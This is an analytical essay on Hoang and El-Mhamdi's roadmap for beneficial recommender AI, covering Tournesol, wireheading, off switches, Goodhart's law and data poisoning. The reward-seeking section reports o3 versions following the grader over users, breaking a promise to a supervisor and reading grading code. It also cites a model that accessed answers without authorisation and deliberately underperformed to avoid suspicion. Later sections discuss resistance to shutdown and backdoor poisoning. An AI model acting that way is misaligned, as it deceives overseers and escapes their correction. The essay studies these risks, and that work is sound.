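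An algorithm needs evidence of people's volitions to learn them, and Hoang suggests that what people say when asked may be better evidence than what they do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) gives this idea some support. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed users both sets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

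Users liked the algorithm's tweets only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Its tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the tweeter's political opponents (0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So what people do and what they say they want differ, at least in politics, although a difference of 0.18 is small.

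Milli and colleagues then built a feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets by opponents. Still, the result suggests that asking people what they want removes some of the effects of impulsive clicking but leaves their partisanship in place. Charlie would have to go beyond what people say, unless our better selves are just as partisan.

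An algorithm that overrides what people do can still rely on what they say, but the idea becomes paternalistic when the algorithm overrides both and relies only on its own prediction. Yudkowsky wrote that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering in others' lives. He thought a superintelligent AI needed different precautions, since granting someone a fatal wish doesn't help them either. His rule for humans seems to fit a recommender better, because a recommender belongs to a company with its own interests.

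Hoang replies that our better selves would probably be "more right" than we are, noting how far common views of slavery, homosexuality and gender discrimination have changed. This is a good reason to think that some of our present views are wrong, but it does not show that an algorithm can tell which ones. Hoang partly accepts this, saying that algorithms should take account of their uncertainty about our volitions. Yudkowsky concluded from the same uncertainty that an AI should be much readier to prevent something people would regret than to push them towards something they do not yet want. A recommender would then need less evidence to stop promoting a miracle cure than to start promoting a political cause.

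It is also hard to check whether the algorithm has got someone's volition right. Fred can open box B and look. Hoang describes volition learning as mostly a prediction problem, but the prediction is about a wiser person who does not exist, so it can't be checked that way. Waiting to see what people come to believe wouldn't work either, because a recommender can change their beliefs and so make its own predictions come true. Hoang even hopes that algorithms will help people become more like their better selves, which would make this problem worse. Short-term volitions are easier to test, since a site can ask a viewer the next morning whether she is glad she stayed up. But her answer won't show what she would think of a moral question after years of reflection.

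Hoang proposes that a vote among everyone's volitions should decide. But before the vote, someone must decide what counts as being better informed and how to extrapolate each voter's wishes. His standard of "good enough" reduces this problem for false cures, which almost nobody would want after learning the facts, but it helps less with hate speech, where informed people disagree about what to remove.

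### Tournesol

Hoang and El Mhamdi soon tried some of this in practice. In *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), they and their co-authors describe a platform of that name, French for "sunflower", on which volunteers compare YouTube videos. They argue that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, so the first step is to collect a large and trustworthy set of human judgements.

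A contributor chooses two videos and moves a slider between 0 (the left one is far better) and 100 (the right one is far better). By default, she judges which video Tournesol should recommend widely. She can also compare them on nine optional criteria, such as reliability, clarity and whether they encourage better habits, and say how confident she is. Her answer to the default question is already somewhat closer to a volition than a simple preference would be, because it is about what other people should see rather than what she feels like watching.

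The software estimates a score from each contributor for each video, along with a global score for the video. It chooses individual scores that fit the contributor's comparisons while staying fairly close to the global scores. With many active contributors, the global score becomes the median of the individual ones, as in majority judgment. A contributor's influence on a video's score is proportional to n/(n + 3), where n is the number of comparisons she has made with that video. She reaches half her maximum influence after three comparisons and three-quarters after nine. In 2021 a few people provided most of the comparisons. The formula limits their influence on any one video's score, but they still strongly influenced which videos got a score at all.

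In the first version of the formula, if a contributor left the slider in the middle to indicate that two videos were equally good, her answer had no effect on the scores. Tournesol later adopted a generalised Bradley-Terry model, in which a middle position pulls the two scores together. In one form of that model, a slider three-quarters of the way to the right implies that the right-hand video is about 1.8 points better.

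Hoang and colleagues also ran into the problem that John's 5 may not mean the same as Jane's 5. On Tournesol, one contributor kept the slider near the middle, while an account named after Hoang's YouTube channel used more extreme positions for similar videos. The platform now rescales contributors' scores before combining them.

Comparisons take effort, and the team has reconsidered whether to rely on them alone. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) propose combining them with ordinary ratings, which are quicker to give but often don't separate the best videos because they all get top marks. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary video of neutral quality. In simulations with a fixed amount of effort, using both worked better than using either alone when the priority was to rank the top videos correctly and the system concentrated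 comparisons on those videos. The data were synthetic, so it remains to be seen how much real volunteers would gain.

Tournesol's volunteers are probably not representative either. Hoang and colleagues expected too many of them to be young, technically minded men, and considered giving more weight to people from underrepresented communities. They also wanted experts to have more say on subjects such as vaccines. Initially, only contributors with an email address from a trusted institution could affect the global scores, a security measure that excluded most people. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* reported that the platform made recommendations in English, French and German. The team had to make all these choices, which affect whose judgement counts, before any voting could begin.

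Volition learning was still an open problem for Tournesol in 2021. The platform recorded how long contributors took to answer and how they moved the slider, because this might help separate careful judgements from hasty ones. Tournesol also has little influence over YouTube's recommendation system, which first worried Hoang and El Mhamdi. Its browser extension, according to Tournesol, adds the platform's recommendations to a user's YouTube home page, but people who have not installed it see only what YouTube chooses. In the book's terms, Hoang and El Mhamdi have tried to make a beneficial AI, and the harder task of making YouTube's AI beneficial remains.

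## How would the system be kept honest and secure?

Even if Erin, Dave and Charlie produce sensible scores, Alice still has to pursue them in the right way. Hoang thinks it is probably a bad idea to reward her directly with the score that Charlie expects her actions to bring. If she works out how the others calculate her reward, she could maximise it by corrupting the calculation instead of making anyone better off. On a video site, for example, she might promote videos that urge viewers to give top marks in the site's surveys.

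AI researchers call this wireheading. In chapter 14 of the book, El Mhamdi and Hoang compare it to taking drugs to feel rewarded. They think designing rewards to prevent it is perhaps the most critical and most neglected challenge in making AI robustly beneficial.

### Paying Alice to protect the reward system

Bob's task is to reward Alice for keeping the other three reliable. Hoang suggests lowering her reward when Erin's data are poor or when Dave is unsure about the state of the world. Suppose her reward is Charlie's score minus Dave's reported uncertainty. With poor data, the score is 60 and the uncertainty 20, so her reward is 40. If she diverts some resources to collecting better data, the score falls to 57 but the uncertainty falls to 8, so her reward rises to 49. If Bob makes the penalty too large, Alice will keep improving the data even when this leaves viewers worse off.

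The same formula gives Alice a reason to corrupt Dave. If she can make the system report a score of 100 and no uncertainty, she earns 100. She could also reduce the uncertainty by showing viewers videos so uniform that the viewers become easy to predict. Bob therefore needs his own way to judge how well the others are working, and Hoang says this seems to be an open problem.

Hoang also suggests making Alice prove that she behaved correctly. In an interactive proof, a weak computer checks a much stronger computer's claim by asking random questions, which the stronger one would very probably fail if the claim were false. Such a proof might show that Alice ran the agreed program, but it can't show that the program is good for viewers.

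Hoang also wants Alice to improve the reward system, since the first versions of Erin, Dave and Charlie will have flaws. Researchers usually call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it, but Hoang wants to program the corrections in, so that Alice has an incentive to make them herself. The biggest gap in the roadmap seems to be how to distinguish upgrading the reward system from tampering with it, since both change how it computes rewards. If the current version of Charlie has to make that distinction, it will do so with the flaws that the upgrade should fix.

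### Do real systems seek reward?

In 2019, a system that reasons about how its rewards are calculated was largely a thought experiment. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI for safety, tested for something close to it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs.

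Such a model is hard to spot, because it behaves like a helpful one whenever the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards one coding style while users prefer another, and the other learned the reverse. This let the researchers see whether the model followed the grader's preference or the users'.

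They applied this test to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In an honesty test from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, but 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

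These models followed the grader rather than tampering with it, so this is not yet wireheading. Some behaviour came closer. In some tests, versions of o3 looked for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report about a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

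A reward-seeking Alice suits Bob in one respect, since his method depends on her responding to what he rewards. But if she behaves well only for the reward, she has no reason to continue when he isn't checking or rewards the wrong thing. Her good test results would then be a poor guide to her behavior elsewhere. The evidence comes from a few models without safety training, mostly on coding tasks, but it makes the book's concern about incentives look well founded.

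### The off switch

People will want to be able to turn Alice off in case Bob's incentives fail. In chapter 8, El Mhamdi and Hoang argue that this is much harder than it sounds. To stop YouTube's recommender, someone would probably have to convince a large part of the company's board. They add that an easy switch might itself be a flaw, the kind of backdoor software engineers try to avoid, because a hacker or a tired, drunk or blackmailed engineer could press it. El Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that AIs should be safe "despite humans".

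A switch adds risk, but designers can keep that risk small. Suppose five people hold keys and any three of them can stop the system. If each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least three are is about 1 in 100,000. The true risk would be higher because one attack might reach several of them at once, but stopping a recommender by mistake does limited harm, since viewers could fall back on searches and subscriptions. Without a switch, people would rely entirely on Bob, whose job nobody yet knows how to do. If boards are reluctant to stop a profitable system, that is a reason to require a switch by law and specify who may use it.

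Alice might also resist being switched off. Chapter 10 introduces instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals have reasons to seek the same means. One of these is staying on, because a system that is off earns no reward. Hoang's paper cites a 2017 article by El Mhamdi and three colleagues on the related problem of interrupting learning systems safely, but groups it with the restrictions on learning that Hoang thinks developers may not adopt.

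### When a measure becomes a target

Alice can do harm without tampering with anything, simply by maximising a measure that is slightly wrong. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when this happens. They write

M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal, M is the measure and ξ (xi) is the error. Imagine a company that builds many versions of a recommender and keeps the ones with the highest M. It will tend to keep versions with a high G, but also versions with a large positive error. Which of these effects wins depends on how often ξ is extreme.

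If the errors are normally distributed (a bell curve), extreme ones are so rare that the versions with the highest M usually have a high G too. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, a few are enormous, and the versions with the highest M may have scored so high mostly because of error.

Suppose that G lies between 0 and 1, and that errors above any large threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. The company keeps only versions with M of at least 10. A perfect version, with G = 1, needs an error of at least 9 to qualify. Such errors average 13.5, so the perfect versions that qualify have an average M of 14.5. A worthless version, with G = 0, needs an error of at least 10. Such errors average 15, and so does M. Among the versions the company keeps, the worthless ones therefore have a higher average score than the perfect ones.

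El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, the correlation only falls to zero. If the error is independent of a bounded goal, as in this example, stricter selection first raises the goal's expected value, then returns it to what a random choice would give. If the error can depend on the goal, the expected value can fall without limit, as it does in a case they construct.

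They also give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between M and G across all versions, selecting a smaller fraction of the versions than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By their figures, the narrowest justified selection is the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9, the top 14% at 0.99, and the top 1% at 0.99995. Their rough condition for normally distributed errors is far more lenient and would let the company select the top one in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

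The rule is approximate. If the goal is heavy-tailed too, the trouble may start much later, or never. But where it applies, a company needs to stop optimising while the measure is still rising, which is another reason to keep an off switch.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the problem with a simulated recommender. Each video is a number, and the viewer initially likes videos near 0.2. After each video, she says whether she would have preferred a higher or a lower number, and the recommender adjusts. Her taste also drifts towards what she has watched. The measure gives her original taste the weight of 50 past videos, but its real weight is only 5, so the designers underestimate how easily the recommender changes her taste.

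The researchers tried 100,000 versions, which differed in how much they adjusted after each answer. The correlation between the measure and the true goal was 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the highest score of any version was 56,539.

That failure is dramatic, but the way the simulation scores satisfaction makes extreme results likely. A video that matches the viewer's taste exactly is worth 100,000 points, and one that misses by 0.1 is worth about 100, so a few near-perfect matches can account for most of the total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. The score also compares videos with the viewer's current taste, so it counts her as satisfied even if the recommender gave her that taste. Such a goal would conflict with the book's chapter on volitions.

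Most of these results assume that G and ξ are independent. This is doubtful for a recommender, since watch time may overstate a video's value most for viewers who are addicted. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and study two cases:

- When the goal and the error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among top scores still goes to zero, but the goal keeps rising. They call this benign.
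- In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Maximising the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, though this depends on how they linked the two.

The 2024 paper uses "strong" to mean a negative correlation among the top scores, while the 2025 paper uses it to mean that the goal goes to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore use "weak" for the case with a bounded goal and independent heavy-tailed errors, which the earlier paper called "strong". Neither paper measures the errors of a real recommender, so it is unknown which case applies to YouTube.

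El-Mhamdi did part of the work on the 2024 paper while at Google, which owns YouTube. According to a footnote, the paper stalled there because it named YouTube as an example of the alignment problem. The footnote says that some of the main reviewers of "sensitive topics" would accept the paragraph if it named other platforms but not YouTube. Google does not appear to have replied publicly to this account.

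It fits earlier reporting, however. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) lists web content recommendation systems among the topics that needed extra review. A senior manager told the researchers behind one paper on recommendation technology to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The researchers then removed all references to Google products, including YouTube. Google declined to comment to Reuters. Outsiders cannot easily check a recommender's objective, so such editing removes one of the few ways the public can learn about its flaws.

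### Hacked machines and honest disagreement

So far Bob has been a single computer, and if it crashes, Alice gets no rewards. Large recommenders already run on many machines, and the roadmap would likewise use many Bobs and combine their rewards. Byzantine failures are harder to handle than crashes because some machines send arbitrary or malicious messages instead of stopping.

Suppose someone hacks one of five reward computers so that it reports 1,000, while the others report 4, 5, 5 and 6. The mean jumps to 204, but the median is 5. A hacker who controls three of the five can control the median too, and Hoang warns that malicious newcomers could behave well until there are enough of them to take over. They could then feed Alice infinite rewards.

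The median also works less well when honest participants disagree. If five honest people give scores of 4.8, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, two fake accounts that each report 1,000 move the median from 5 to 5.1. If the honest scores are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the same attack moves it from 5 to 7. Attackers who report less extreme scores are also harder to notice when honest scores vary widely.

Training a large model involves this kind of aggregation for billions of numbers at once. The algorithm uses each user's data to compute a small change to every parameter, then averages the changes across users. Even if an attacker can shift each parameter only slightly, the combined shift can be large. A shift of 0.01 in each of a million parameters moves the model a Euclidean distance of 10, and with a trillion parameters the distance is 10,000.

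In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, including Hoang, argue that large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. They assume that these models learn from user-generated data, that they need a huge number of parameters to memorise it, and that the users differ greatly from one another. They then reason that secure training is in general at least as hard as computing a secure average, which has provable limits.

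Suppose, for example, that ninety accounts give a video 0 out of 10 and ten accounts give it 10. If the ten are fake, the average of the honest scores is 0. If the ten are honest and ten of the other ninety are fake, that average is 1.11. The data are identical in both cases, so any algorithm must be wrong by at least 0.55 in one of them. In general, if f of N accounts may be fake and honest data can lie up to a distance Δ from the centre, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than fΔ/(N − f).

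The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title claims. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in every thousand, where no method can guarantee a squared error below a million. But they assume that honest data spread out as the number of parameters grows, so the squared spread here is about a trillion. The error is therefore about a thousandth of the spread, the same as the share of malicious users, and adding parameters does not change that proportion.

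The limit also depends on how much honest users disagree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that an honest majority with enough data can make learning secure when honest users' data are alike. They think such similarity is unrealistic for large models, since people would complete a sentence such as "vaccines are" very differently.

Developers could train only on sources they trust, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this would make models much less accurate. They put English Wikipedia at about 4 billion words and estimate that a billion people write a million billion words in a decade. A company could still make that trade-off and accept lower accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect companies to choose accuracy, so they call for a moratorium on rushed deployment.

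Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, gives a stronger reason to worry about model size. He studied two simple kinds of model, linear and logistic regression, trained with standard defences on honest data that point in random directions. If there are H honest and P poisoned data points, attackers can manipulate the model arbitrarily once it has at least 169H²/P² parameters. With one poisoned point for every 100 honest ones, that threshold is 1.69 million parameters. Large language models have far more, but the theorem does not directly apply to them because they are much more complicated.

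### What poisoning experiments have found

Recent experiments on language models support the warning about poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that attackers need a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the training data, so they don't have to produce much more poison to attack larger models. Almost the same number worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times more clean data. Further training on clean data weakened the effect somewhat.

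Safety training may not remove the effects of poisoned data either. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises experiments in which an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the early training data could plant behaviour that survived later training on human feedback. Controlling 0.001% was enough for an attack that only made the model malfunction. In another study it describes, a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden harmful behaviour much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

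These results support the claim that large models are vulnerable, but they do not test the impossibility argument. The theorem limits how accurately an algorithm can average honest people's data. Many of the attacks instead plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model's accuracy is otherwise unaffected, so it could have a tiny average error and still be dangerous.

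Defence may still be possible despite these experiments. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes defences at every stage. Developers can remove suspicious examples before training, reduce their influence during training, or use a small set of clean data afterwards to look for signs of poisoning. This last approach fits Erin's job in the roadmap, because even a small trustworthy dataset, such as Tournesol's, could help check a model trained on much worse data.

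El-Mhamdi and colleagues also want each person to have a unique, verifiable digital identity, which would make it harder to create fake accounts. This would help most against attacks that depend on a large share of users, and less against those that need only a fixed number of examples, since one real person can post many.
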